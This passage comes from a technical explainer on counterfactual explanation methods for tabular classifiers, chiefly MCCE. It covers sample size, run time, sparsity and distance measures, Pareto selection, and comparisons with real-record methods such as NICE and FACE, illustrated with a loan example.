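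Redelmeier and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that conditioning on the decision eliminates the risk of drawing no valid row, because one person out of 1,000 got no counterfactual at K = 10. At K = 1,000, MCCE found a counterfactual for every person in all four data sets. Redelmeier and colleagues ran the ablation only on Adult, where the classifier puts most people in the undesired class. In Give Me Some Credit, 93% of borrowers have the desired label, so a generator without the decision variable would presumably do better there than on Adult.

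### How many rows to draw

Redelmeier and colleagues also measured how the results on Adult change with K when MCCE does condition on the decision. The times are totals for all 1,000 people.

| K | L0 | L1 | Sampling time (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 1.59 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 3.39 | 1.10 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.93 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.70 | 0.56 | 4.4 | 15.4 |
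| 5,000 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 21.3 | 37.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.43 | 0.43 | 42.6 | 64.1 |
| 25,000 | 2.39 | 0.41 | 106.9 | 140.2 |

The total time is roughly 9.4 seconds plus 5.2 seconds for every thousand rows per person. Increasing the number of rows from 10 to 1,000 adds only about 6 seconds and lowers the average number of changed features by more than one. Increasing it from 1,000 to 25,000 adds 125 seconds and lowers L0 from 2.70 to 2.39 and L1 from 0.56 to 0.41.

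These diminishing returns are partly common to any search through random candidates. Suppose we rank the rows from best to worst by any rule, without ties. The last of $n$ independent rows is equally likely to have any rank, so it beats all the earlier ones with probability $1/n$. The expected number of times that the best row so far changes is therefore $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$ after $N$ rows, which is close to $\ln N + 0.58$. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives this result for any sequence of independent draws from one distribution. On average, the first 1,000 rows bring about 7.5 such improvements, and the next 24,000 only 3.2 more.

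The size of the improvements depends on the number of features. *The average distance of the n-th neighbour in a uniform distribution* (Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarti and Chakraborti, 2018) reviews the formula for the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. When $N$ random points are spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, this distance is proportional to $N^{-1/D}$. Halving it takes $2^D$ times as many points, which is 4 times as many with two features and 1,024 times with ten. Real features are correlated and often categorical, so the formula does not apply exactly to a candidate table. But it suggests that tables with many numerical features need a much larger K than Adult does. Redelmeier and colleagues also expect more complex data to require more samples.

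Under this formula, L1 would fall by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in K. It fell by 42% between 10 and 100 rows and by 40% between 100 and 1,000, but by only 23% between 1,000 and 10,000. The slowdown makes sense because the bank has refused the applicant, so even the closest approved record is some distance away and L1 can't approach zero.

For most people in Adult, the lowest L0 that MCCE can realistically reach is about 2, because at least one feature has to change and nearly every generated row also has a new census weight. The average of 2.39 at K = 25,000 is already close to that.

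The number of different rows is also limited, because MCCE can only combine values that the leaves contain. The two trees in the ten-person example can produce only twenty different rows. A table of 1,000 rows will almost certainly contain all twenty, and drawing more adds only duplicates. The limit is much higher with more features. For Give Me Some Credit, which has nine changeable features, leaves with five different values each would allow $5^9$ combinations, about 2 million.

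A larger K also makes unusual rows more likely to appear. A kind of row that makes up one in 10,000 of those the trees generate will appear in about 10% of tables with 1,000 rows and 92% of tables with 25,000. If it is the closest valid row, MCCE will return it. K thus works as a loose version of the threshold $\epsilon$ in the definition of plausibility, because rows with a probability far below $1/K$ seldom get into the table. The lower L0 and L1 at large K may therefore come with lower plausibility. Redelmeier and colleagues did not measure plausibility at different values of K, so the size of this effect is unknown.

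Everyone in the experiment got the same number of rows. Given the hit probability, a bank could probably draw fewer rows overall by starting with a small table, counting the valid rows for each combination of fixed values, and drawing more only where there were few.

### How computing time grows

Redelmeier and colleagues work out how the time for each step grows with the size of the problem, using $O(\cdot)$ notation, which gives the growth rate and ignores constant factors. Let $u$ be the number of fixed features, $q$ the number of changeable ones, $n_{\text{train}}$ the number of training records and $n_{\text{test}}$ the number of people to explain.

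Fitting one tree takes time proportional to the number of columns it can split on, multiplied by $n_{\text{train}} \log n_{\text{train}}$. The tree for the $i$-th changeable feature has $u + i$ such columns, namely the fixed features, the decision and the $i - 1$ changeable features before it. Over all $q$ trees, that makes $qu + q(q+1)/2$ columns. In the loan example, the tree for loans has two columns and the tree for income has three, and the formula gives five. The time for fitting is therefore

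$$O(q(u+q)\, n_{\text{train}} \log n_{\text{train}})$$

Doubling the number of changeable features roughly quadruples the fitting time when few features are fixed.

To sample a value, MCCE follows a tree from the top down to a leaf, which takes about $\log n_{\text{train}}$ steps if the tree is reasonably balanced. It does this for each changeable feature in each of the $K$ rows for each person, so sampling takes

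$$O(n_{\text{test}}\, K\, q \log n_{\text{train}})$$

Finally, MCCE scores every row with the classifier and compares the row with the factual. This takes $O(n_{\text{test}} K (u+q))$ time if the classifier's running time grows at most linearly with the number of features.

To check these formulas, Redelmeier and colleagues simulated data. Every feature came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and any two features had a correlation of 0.5. The classifier added up the features and approved anyone with a positive total, which is about half of the people. No feature was fixed. They ran MCCE on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and averaged the times over ten runs. Some of the results, in seconds, are:

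| People | Features | Training records | K | Fitting | Sampling | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.25 | 5.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 30 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 12.05 | 5.39 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 30 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12.06 | 24.87 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 30 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 12.00 | 268.76 | 6.03 |

The fitting times agree fairly well with the theory. Going from 5 features to 30 raises the number of columns to consider from 15 to 465, a factor of 31, and fitting took 25 times as long. Ten times as many training records made fitting take 9.6 times as long, slightly less than the formula implies. The number of training records hardly affected the sampling time, as expected, since sampling time grows with the logarithm of that number.

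Sampling time grew faster with the number of features than the formula predicts. With 10,000 training records, sampling for one person took almost 12 times as long with six times as many features. The shortcut for identical rows may explain this, because it saves the most work in the first few columns, and those make up a larger share of a table with five features than of one with thirty.

The longest time in the table, 269 seconds to sample for 50 people, is also the easiest to reduce. No features were fixed in this simulation, so all 50 people could have shared one candidate table. Sampling took 50 times as long for 50 people as for one, so the program evidently drew a new candidate table for each person. With a shared one, sampling would have taken about 5 seconds. Sharing saves less time on real data, where people differ in their fixed features.

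For a bank that explains decisions one at a time, however, speed is hardly a reason to keep K small. With 30 features and 10,000 records, fitting the trees takes 12 seconds. After that, drawing and searching a table of 10,000 rows for one applicant takes about a second.

The search was quick in the simulation partly because adding up 30 numbers takes a computer almost no time. It takes longer with a slower classifier. When Redelmeier and colleagues replaced the neural network on Adult with a random forest of 200 trees, the total time for 1,000 people rose from 15 to 37 seconds, which they attribute to the time the forest needs to score the rows. Restoring the original categories in Adult, where the country feature alone has 41, also raised the total, to 30 seconds, because the trees then have many more possible splits to consider.

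Redelmeier and colleagues also simulated data with the same dimensions as the four real data sets, using K = 1,000. MCCE took 27 seconds on the simulated version of Adult, 50 on Give Me Some Credit, 7 on German Credit and 49 on FICO. They call this a relatively good match to the times on the real data, which they give as 25, 32, 6 and 34 seconds. In their main experiment, however, the same real data sets took 15, 20, 4 and 15 seconds, so the simulated data took between 1.8 and 3.1 times as long. The simulated features are all continuous, which gives each tree many more places to split than the two-valued columns in Adult and German Credit do. The times on simulated data are therefore probably too high for tables with many categorical features.

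## Choosing one record from the candidates

Many rows in the candidate table would get the applicant a loan, but the bank only needs to show the applicant one. MCCE first discards every row that the classifier rejects. Of the rest, it keeps only those that change the fewest features. It then returns the remaining row closest to the applicant by Gower distance, which works for tables with both numbers and categories.

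### Sparsity and Gower distance

Let $x$ be the factual, $e$ a candidate and $p$ the number of features, including the fixed ones. Sparsity is the number of features that differ:

$$\text{sparsity} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}[e_j \neq x_j]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the 2021 preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues print an equals sign in this formula where they mean "not equal". Anyone who codes the printed version and keeps the rows with the lowest value will get the rows that change the most features.

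The Gower distance averages the size of the change over all features:

$$\text{Gower distance} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases} |e_j - x_j| / R_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ is numerical} \\ \mathbb{1}[e_j \neq x_j] & \text{if feature } j \text{ is categorical} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_j$ is the feature's range, its largest value in the data minus its smallest. The result lies between 0 and 1, but the published tables use a variant that can exceed 1.

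Suppose the number of loans has a range of 5 and income a range of 100 thousand. Of the seven candidates drawn earlier for the applicant with 3 loans and an income of 45 thousand, the bank refuses (2, 48), and three of the other six change only one feature:

- (3, 62): (17/100) / 3 = 0.057
- (3, 70): (25/100) / 3 = 0.083
- (1, 45): (2/5) / 3 = 0.133

MCCE returns (3, 62), so the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved them with an income of 62 thousand, slightly more than the 60 thousand they needed.

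The bank could find the same record with fewer predictions by sorting the rows by sparsity, then by distance, and checking them in order until the classifier approves one. In this example, it would approve the first row. This saves time with a slow classifier, such as a large random forest.

Dividing by the range makes the distance sensitive to outliers. With a range of 100 thousand, a raise of 40 thousand adds as much to the distance as paying off two loans. If a single customer earning a million widened the range to 1,000 thousand, the raise would have to be 400 thousand to add that much. The median absolute deviation, which Wachter and colleagues use, would hardly change.

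### The price of changing a category

A change of category always adds 1 to the sum, while a numerical change adds 1 only if it spans the feature's whole range. If the bank also recorded whether people rent or own their home, going from renting to owning would add as much to the applicant's sum as a raise of 100 thousand. Among rows that change the same number of features, MCCE will therefore usually return one that changes numbers, even by a lot. In Adult, capital gains go up to 99,999 dollars, so the gain of 34,095 dollars that MCCE returned for a 20-year-old adds about a third as much as a change of marital status.

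Other distances weight changes differently. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), who present the R package *counterfactuals*, describe the distance used in Google's What-If Tool. It divides numerical changes by the feature's standard deviation and counts a change of category as the probability that two random records share the same category. That probability is 0.5 if half of the customers rent and half own, and 0.82 if 90% own and the rest rent. A change of one standard deviation in income therefore counts for more than any change of category. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest replacing the Gower distance with value difference metrics, which treat two categories as close when people in them tend to get similar outcomes.

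### Priorities, weights and the Pareto set

MCCE chooses a record by validity first, then sparsity (changing few features), then distance, in strict order of priority. The argument for sparsity is psychological, and according to *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020), the explainable AI literature had not specifically tested it. Redelmeier and colleagues say users can drop the sparsity step if the number of changes doesn't matter to them.

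Under a strict order, one fewer changed feature outweighs any difference in distance. If the table contained only (3, 95) and (2, 50), MCCE would choose (3, 95), which requires the applicant to more than double their income, to 95 thousand. They would also get the loan by paying off one existing loan and earning 5 thousand more, as in (2, 50).

A tolerance can soften this strict order. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025) also uses a strict order, but treats two candidates as tied if their scores differ by at most 0.01, and then compares them on the next score. MCCE would need a larger tolerance for sparsity. One of FICO's 23 features is 0.043 of the full scale, so it would take a tolerance of about 0.05 to keep rows with one extra change. Those rows can be worth keeping, as Redelmeier and colleagues' plot of all the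 valid rows for one borrower in Give Me Some Credit shows. The sparsest changed five features, but some rows that changed six, at a slightly larger distance, had a feasibility score close to 0, meaning they were almost identical to real records.

To compare the strict order with other rules, suppose the bank draws one more row, (2, 50), and adds a plausibility score. This score is the Gower distance to the nearest of the ten approved 40-year-olds listed earlier, so lower is better. The valid rows are now:

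| Loans | Income | Changed features | Gower distance | Distance to nearest approved record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 70 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 45 | 1 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 52 | 2 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 70 | 2 | 0.283 | 0.107 |

The strict order still returns (3, 62).

In the preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of five scores: Gower distance, sparsity, feasibility, redundancy (the number of changes that one could undo individually) and yNN (the share of a counterfactual's nearest real records that the classifier puts in the same class). They say to keep the rows with the largest sum, but every score except yNN is better when it is lower. With equal weights on the three scores in the table, (0, 70), the row farthest from the applicant, has the largest sum. For the rule to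 work, the bank should subtract the yNN term and keep the row with the smallest sum. Redelmeier and colleagues did not use the sum in their experiments.

With this correction, equal weights on the three scores select (3, 62). Sparsity is a count, so one extra changed feature adds as much as the largest possible Gower distance, and the sum behaves almost like the strict order. If plausibility has 10 times the weight of distance and sparsity has no weight, the sum is smallest for (2, 50). If distance and sparsity have equal weights and plausibility has 30 times the weight of either, it is smallest for (1, 45).

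Doyle-Finch and Freitas reject weighted sums because the weights are largely arbitrary. For example, it is hard to say why 10 would be a better weight than 30. They think people find it much easier to rank goals than to give each one a number. They also cite an experiment with GeCo, which uses a weighted sum, where a higher weight on sparsity led to counterfactuals that changed a single feature by a large amount.

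Someone who doesn't want to set weights or priorities can return the Pareto set, which contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the table, (3, 62) dominates (3, 70), (1, 50) and both rows with no loans, which leaves (3, 62), (1, 45) and (2, 50). Any weighted sum with positive weights has its minimum in this set. Without the plausibility score, the set would contain only (3, 62), which is the closest row and changes only one feature.

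Pareto sets can be large. Dandl and colleagues ran MOC (Multi-Objective Counterfactuals), an evolutionary method that repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of candidates, for a customer in the German credit data. The customer's predicted probability of being a good risk was 38%, and the target was at least 60%. MOC returned 82 records, of which 40 reached the target. The first three printed change only the loan amount, lowering it from 12,680 to 7,460, 7,054 and 6,435. Each successive record is slightly farther from the customer but slightly closer to real records, so none of the three dominates another.

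Dandl and colleagues prefer a set of counterfactuals to a single one because a set is more likely to contain something that suits a person's unstated preferences. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, reduce the set to one record automatically because they worry about choice overload, citing studies in which people chose better from a few options than from many. For a 24-year-old in the Adult dataset, nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Stępka and colleagues removed the invalid ones and those that changed race, sex or native country, which left 59, and then removed the dominated ones, which left 13. From these they took the record closest to an ideal point, an imaginary record with the best value found on each score. The chosen record changed the person's capital gain from 0 to 17,327 dollars.

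The ideal point method has no explicit weights, but it has to put the scores on a common scale, and the choice of scaling has the same effect as a choice of weights. If the bank rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 within the Pareto set of the loan example, (3, 62) and (1, 45) are equally far from the ideal point, because a plausibility difference of 0.003 then counts as much as a distance difference of 0.077. If it rescales over all seven valid rows, (3, 62) is much closer.

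Doyle-Finch and Freitas compared a strict order with MOC's Pareto selection for three types of classifier on five data sets. About 94% of the counterfactuals chosen by strict order were valid, against about 45% of those from MOC. The two approaches did about equally well on MOC's other three scores. MOC treats validity as one of its four scores, so a record the classifier rejects can stay in the set if it is close enough to the person. MCCE removes rejected records first, so it could use a Pareto set afterwards without this problem.

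### Why rows with few changes are scarce

All these rules choose only from the rows in the table. When there are many numerical features, hardly any row leaves most of them unchanged, because MCCE seldom draws exactly the value the applicant already has, as with the census weight in Adult.

Suppose each drawn value matches the applicant's with probability 1/5, independently of the others. With two changeable features, 32% of rows change exactly one. With 22, as in FICO, about one row in 27 trillion does. The sparsest of 1,000 rows would typically change about 11 features, and the sparsest of 25,000 about 9. This model is rough because real features are not independent and the chance of a match varies between them, but it suggests that a bigger table won't solve the problem.

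The results of Redelmeier and colleagues fit this pattern:

| Data set | Changeable numerical features | All features | Average number changed by MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 13 | 2.70 |
| German Credit | 6 | 20 | 3.62 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9 | 10 | 4.52 |
| FICO | 20 | 23 | 12.67 |

The number of changes rises with the number of numerical features, not the total number of features. German Credit has twice as many features as Give Me Some Credit, but most of them are categorical, and a random draw often reproduces the applicant's category, especially when the feature has only two values. On FICO, MCCE's counterfactuals change more than half of a person's record on average.

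### Setting needless changes back

Many of these changes may not affect the decision, so after the search the bank could restore the original values one at a time and keep each restoration that leaves the record valid. For the row (1, 50), restoring the income to 45 thousand gives a score of 35, and the bank still approves. Restoring the loans to 3 instead gives a score of 20, and the bank refuses. The repaired record is (1, 45), which changes one feature instead of two.

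The order in which changes are undone can matter. From (0, 70), the bank can restore either the loans or the income, but not both. Restoring the loans gives (3, 70), at a distance of 0.083, and restoring the income gives (0, 45), at 0.2. A better version therefore tries undoing each remaining change in every round and keeps the best result. For a record with 13 changes, this takes at most 13 + 12 + … + 1 = 91 calls to the classifier, far fewer than the 1,000 that MCCE needs to score its table.

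The repaired record no longer comes from the trees, so it may be less plausible. For example, a row might change a cleaner with 9 years of education to a doctor with 16. If the classifier relies mostly on occupation, restoring the original education keeps the record valid but produces a doctor with 9 years of education. The bank can guard against this by checking the distance to real records after each restoration.

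A more elaborate version chooses which changes to keep by how much each contributes to the score. You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, call their algorithm COLA. It works on the output of any counterfactual method:

1. It matches each person to one or more counterfactuals. If the pairing is unknown, it uses optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance.
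2. It computes a Shapley value for each feature, the feature's average effect on the classifier's score over all the ways of combining the person's other values with the counterfactual's.
3. It turns the absolute Shapley values into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It draws a fixed number of changes with these probabilities, makes those changes and leaves everything else at its original value.

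In the loan example, the change from (3, 45) to (1, 50) adds 20 points through the loans and 5 through the income. If COLA may keep only one change, it therefore returns (1, 45) with probability 0.8 and (3, 50), which the bank refuses, with probability 0.2. The limit on changes covers the whole group of people, so one person may keep several changes and another none. Anyone who needs a valid answer for each person therefore needs to run the classifier again to check the results.

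You et al. tested COLA on four data sets with counterfactuals from five methods, not including MCCE. COLA matched the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26% to 45% of their changes. On the FICO data, it needed 7.7 changed features for the full effect and 2.35 for 80% of it. You et al. measured the effect by comparing the classifier's scores for the whole group with the target scores, so 80% of the effect doesn't mean that 80% of the people got the desired decision.

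*xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) turns COLA into a Python library. The user supplies the data, the fitted preprocessing steps, a scikit-learn or PyTorch model, and counterfactuals from any method, including two built into the library, and sets the maximum number of changes. The library computes one Shapley value per original feature, whereas the earlier experiments computed one per 0/1 column and so split the importance of a categorical feature over several columns.

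The reductions are much smaller than in the earlier paper. Zhu and You tried four generators on German Credit and on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. In nine of their twelve results, the library removed between 8% and 15% of the changes. The largest reduction was 45.3%, although Zhu and You write "up to 50%" in the abstract. The two largest came from DisCount, which changes the records of a whole group of people at once and probably makes more needless changes. Zhu and You say the library preserves validity, but they don't report the share of valid counterfactuals after the repair.

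MCCE makes 12.67 changes on FICO. Cutting these by 8% to 15% would leave about 11 or 12, while the 55% cut that COLA achieved on the same data would leave fewer than 6, so the benefit for MCCE remains uncertain.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (2024) instead caps the number of changed features at $k$ during generation. MCCE would have to apply such a cap during sampling, for instance by holding some features at the person's own values. Applying it afterwards would only discard rows, and on FICO a cap of five would probably leave most people with no counterfactual.

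### Returning several different counterfactuals

Redelmeier and colleagues return one counterfactual per person, but they note that MCCE can return more if the user sets upper limits for sparsity and distance and takes the best rows within them. In the loan example, the best two rows are (3, 62) and (3, 70). The second adds nothing to the first, since it only requires a bigger raise. An applicant who can't get a raise would learn more from (1, 45).

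Diversity measures how much the counterfactuals for one person differ from each other. For $J$ counterfactuals, the preprint by Redelmeier and colleagues gives the formula

$$\text{diversity} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{dist}(e_i, e_j)$$

where dist can be the Gower distance. They describe this as an average, but the formula is a sum that counts every pair twice, so it needs dividing by $J(J-1)$. The difference matters when sets have different sizes. The pair (3, 62) and (1, 45) has a distance of 0.19, so the sum is 0.38. Adding (3, 70) raises the sum to 0.87, although it adds almost nothing new, while the average falls to 0.14.

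DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) builds diversity into the search. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced it, and *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \, \text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

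The first two terms are a prediction loss and a distance, as in Wachter's objective, and the third rewards diversity. DiCE measures diversity with the determinant of a matrix whose entries are $1/(1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j))$. The determinant is 0 if two counterfactuals are identical. It is 0.29 for (3, 62) and (1, 45), and adding (3, 70) lowers it to 0.015. The determinant penalizes near-duplicates much more heavily than the average distance does.

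Requesting more counterfactuals can lower the quality of each one. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that the random-sampling version of DiCE produces less sparse counterfactuals as the number requested per person grows. Redelmeier and colleagues leave the balance between diversity and the quality of each counterfactual to future research.

A simple solution is to group the valid rows in MCCE's table by which features they change and return the closest row from each group. The applicant would get (3, 62), (1, 45) and (2, 50), which mean earning more, paying off two loans, or doing a little of both. This fails with many numerical features because almost every row changes a different combination of features, so the bank would have to undo the unnecessary changes before grouping the rows.

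## Searching real records instead of synthetic ones, and the privacy cost

MCCE's search works on any table of records, so a bank could search its own customer file instead of generating synthetic records. In the loan example, that file contains ten approved people aged 40. Three of them differ from the applicant in only one feature. Two have 3 loans and earn 61 and 64 thousand, and the third has 1 loan and earns 45 thousand. The closest by Gower distance is the person with 3 loans and an income of 61 thousand. The bank could return that record, but it would be showing the applicant another customer's finances.

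### How much the generated rows add

Redelmeier and colleagues used this search as a baseline in their 2021 preprint. For each person, the search takes the training records whose fixed features match that person's and chooses among them by MCCE's rules. On the full Adult and Give Me Some Credit data, it scored better than most of the methods that model how features depend on each other.

Redelmeier and colleagues suspected that it did well because both data sets are large, so they repeated the test with less data. They chose 100 people from each data set and gave the baseline random subsets of the training records to search. They then fitted MCCE's trees to random subsets and explained the same 100 people. On Adult, they found:

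| Training records | Baseline success | Baseline L0 | MCCE success | MCCE L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 4.71 | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 3.61 | 1.00 | 2.27 |
| All | 0.93 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 2.29 |

The baseline never returns an invalid record, so its success rate presumably measures coverage, and a success of 0.13 means that 87 of the 100 people got no counterfactual. The baseline figures come from a single random subset of each size, while those for MCCE average over 50. The baseline's result for 100 records could therefore be quite different with another subset, but the trend is too large to be an accident.

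MCCE also had far more rows to choose from. It drew 50,000 rows per person in the preprint's main comparison, and the run times suggest that it did the same here. On average, only about 330 Adult records share a given person's age and sex, so MCCE searched about 150 times as many rows as the baseline did with the full data. In the 2024 version's ablation, run on 1,000 people, MCCE's average L0 was also 3.19 with K = 1,000 and no decision variable, which suggests how much the number of rows matters.

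The preprint's trees split only where a statistical test finds a relationship, and 100 records seldom provide enough evidence for many splits. The table generated for a 20-year-old therefore probably contained the finances of people of all ages. Such a table has plenty of valid rows that change little, so success and L0 look good even if the rows are unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trees learn realistic relationships from so few records. The feasibility score, which is the average distance to the nearest real records, was worse for MCCE at every size (0.16 to 0.18, against 0.06 to 0.11 for the baseline). This comparison favours the baseline, because its counterfactual is a real record and probably counts as its own nearest neighbour.

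The baseline's feasibility score got worse as the data grew. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that a small sample mostly contains typical people, while a large one is more likely to contain an outlier close to the person being explained. The search ranks rows by closeness, so it picks the outlier. The same can happen in MCCE when K is large.

### Why matching records run out

Adult has about 140 combinations of age and sex, and a sample of 100 records misses most of them. Only about a quarter of its people have the desired label, an income above 50,000 dollars. Give Me Some Credit is easier because only age is fixed and 93% of borrowers have the desired label. With 100 records, the baseline found a counterfactual there for 80 of the 100 people, and with 1,000 it found one for everyone. As the sample grew from 100 records to all of them, the baseline's L0 fell from 7.28 to 4.58 and MCCE's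 from 4.22 to 3.98.

Each additional fixed feature leaves fewer matching records. If the applicant can't pay off any loans this year, only two of the ten approved 40-year-olds still match. If their income is fixed instead of their number of loans, only one matches. MCCE is less affected because its leaves pool similar people. For example, its income tree puts people with 2 or 3 loans in the same leaf, so it can draw from five incomes for someone with 3 loans.

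Even without fixed features, few real records are close to each other. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth compared pairs of records from different classes in 20 common data sets and called a pair good if it differed in at most two features. Good pairs made up less than 1% of pairs in nearly every data set. In German Credit, 99.9% of the 177,000 pairs differed in five features or more. Treating numbers within 1% of each other as equal raised the share of good pairs slightly, but it typically stayed very low.

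A low share of closely matched pairs can be enough, because each person needs only one good match. In a blood alcohol data set, 1.5% of 19 million pairs differed in two features. That is about 285,000 pairs for 9,291 records, or dozens per record on average, although they may be unevenly spread. A low share is more of a problem in a small data set such as German Credit, where each person has only a few hundred possible partners.

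### Copying from the nearest real record

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that lets people examine a classifier with little coding. Given a person's record, the program can find the most similar record that the classifier puts in a different class. This search has no sparsity step, and in its original form it ignores fixed features. Dandl and colleagues extended it to return several nearest records and to accept a target range for the predicted probability.

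*NICE* (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations; Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) starts from a nearly identical search but then reduces the number of changes. It searches for the nearest record in the other class that the classifier classified correctly. For a loan, this would be someone the bank approved who then repaid. Brughmans and colleagues argue that the classifier's decision is better justified near such a record, and that a retrained classifier is more likely to agree with it.

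NICE then copies values from this neighbour into the applicant's record, one feature at a time. Suppose the nearest approved customer in a smaller bank's file is 42, has 2 loans and earns 52 thousand. Copying only the age leaves the applicant's score at 15, copying only the loans raises it to 25, and copying only the income raises it to 22. The version of NICE that aims for sparsity keeps the change with the highest score, so the record now has 2 loans. The bank still refuses the applicant, so NICE tries the remaining features. Copying the income as well raises the score to 32, and the bank approves. The counterfactual is a 40-year-old with 2 loans and an income of 52 thousand, and it may not match any real person.

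A second version of NICE aims for a small distance and divides the gain in score by the added distance:

$$R(x) = \hat{y}\,\frac{f(x_{\text{prev}}) - f(x)}{d(x_0, x) - d(x_0, x_{\text{prev}})}$$

Here $x_0$ is the factual, $x_{\text{prev}}$ is the record before the latest change, and $\hat{y}$ is −1 for a refused applicant, so that a higher score counts as a gain. In the example, this version copies the income first, because gaining 7 points for a distance of 0.07 is a better rate than 10 points for 0.2. It ends at the same record as the other version, which Brughmans and colleagues report happens often.

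A third version aims for plausibility. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and tries to rebuild it, and treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of an unusual record. The formula multiplies the gain in score by the fall in this error. As printed, it gives a positive value to a change that lowers the score and raises the error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Such a change therefore ranks above one that raises both the score and the error. Brughmans and colleagues expect mixed records to have a larger error than either original, so this could happen often.

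NICE always finds a counterfactual if the file contains at least one suitable neighbour, because in the worst case it copies every feature and ends at the neighbour itself. This guarantee requires that NICE be allowed to copy every feature. If the bank forbids copying age and the classifier uses age, the record may still be refused after all the other features have been copied. If the bank accepts only neighbours of the same age, it again faces a shortage of matching records. Redelmeier and colleagues criticise NICE for not treating fixed features properly.

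### A path through real records

A nearby approved record may still be hard to reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, therefore look for one that the person could reach through a series of small steps, each ending at a real record in a well-populated part of the data. FACE stands for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, and it works as follows:

1. It treats every training record as a point and links two points if they are close enough and the step between them is allowed. A rule can forbid changes of sex, for example, or let age only increase.
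2. It gives each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a penalty for low density at its midpoint.
3. It lists the records that the classifier approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions.
4. It finds the cheapest path to any of them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

With the penalty that Poyiadzi and colleagues used in their experiments, the cost of a link between records $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

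$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated density. In the loan example, measure length by adding up the changes divided by each feature's range. Going straight from 45 to 61 thousand with 3 loans has a length of 0.16. If the density halfway is 0.01, because few people with 3 loans earn that much, the step costs 0.16 × 4.61 = 0.74. The applicant could instead move towards a refused customer with 2 loans and 48 thousand, a length of 0.23. At a density of 0.2, this costs 0.37. The next step, to an approved customer with 2 loans and 50 thousand, costs 0.02 at a density of 0.3. FACE prefers this path, with a total of 0.39, although it ends farther from the applicant.

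Step 1 of the published FACE pseudocode seems to contain an error. It leaves two records unlinked only if they are too far apart and the move between them is allowed, so it would link any pair whose move is forbidden. An implementation should link two records only if they are close enough and the move between them is allowed.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on a synthetic data set with two features and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through other zeros. They did not test whether its paths match real changes, leaving that for future work. Each record on a path belongs to a different person, so the path shows that people exist at every stage but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next.

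FACE's results also depend on its settings. On the invented data, strict limits produced no counterfactual and loose ones produced a bad one. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict limits and relaxing them until FACE finds a counterfactual.

The version of FACE in the CARLA library stores a number for every pair of records. For Adult, that is 2.4 billion numbers, or about 19 gigabytes at eight bytes each. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore ran it on only a fraction of the data, which again left the search short of records.

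### When a real record is the better answer

Searching real records avoids combinations of values that never occur together, which generated records may contain. For a 20-year-old in the Adult data, MCCE suggests a capital gain of 34,095 dollars. That would be more convincing if the bank could point to a real 20-year-old with such a gain. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that classifiers are less reliable where data are sparse. Someone who follows advice based on such a region may get the loan and then default.

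Real records also suit people who are already allowed to see the data, such as the Belgian customs officers Brughmans and colleagues describe. An officer who wants to know why the classifier flagged a shipment could compare it with the most similar unflagged one.

A record in the file may still be wrong, however. The popular German Credit file, for example, contains coding errors, so a real row from it can describe a person who never existed.

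### What a counterfactual discloses

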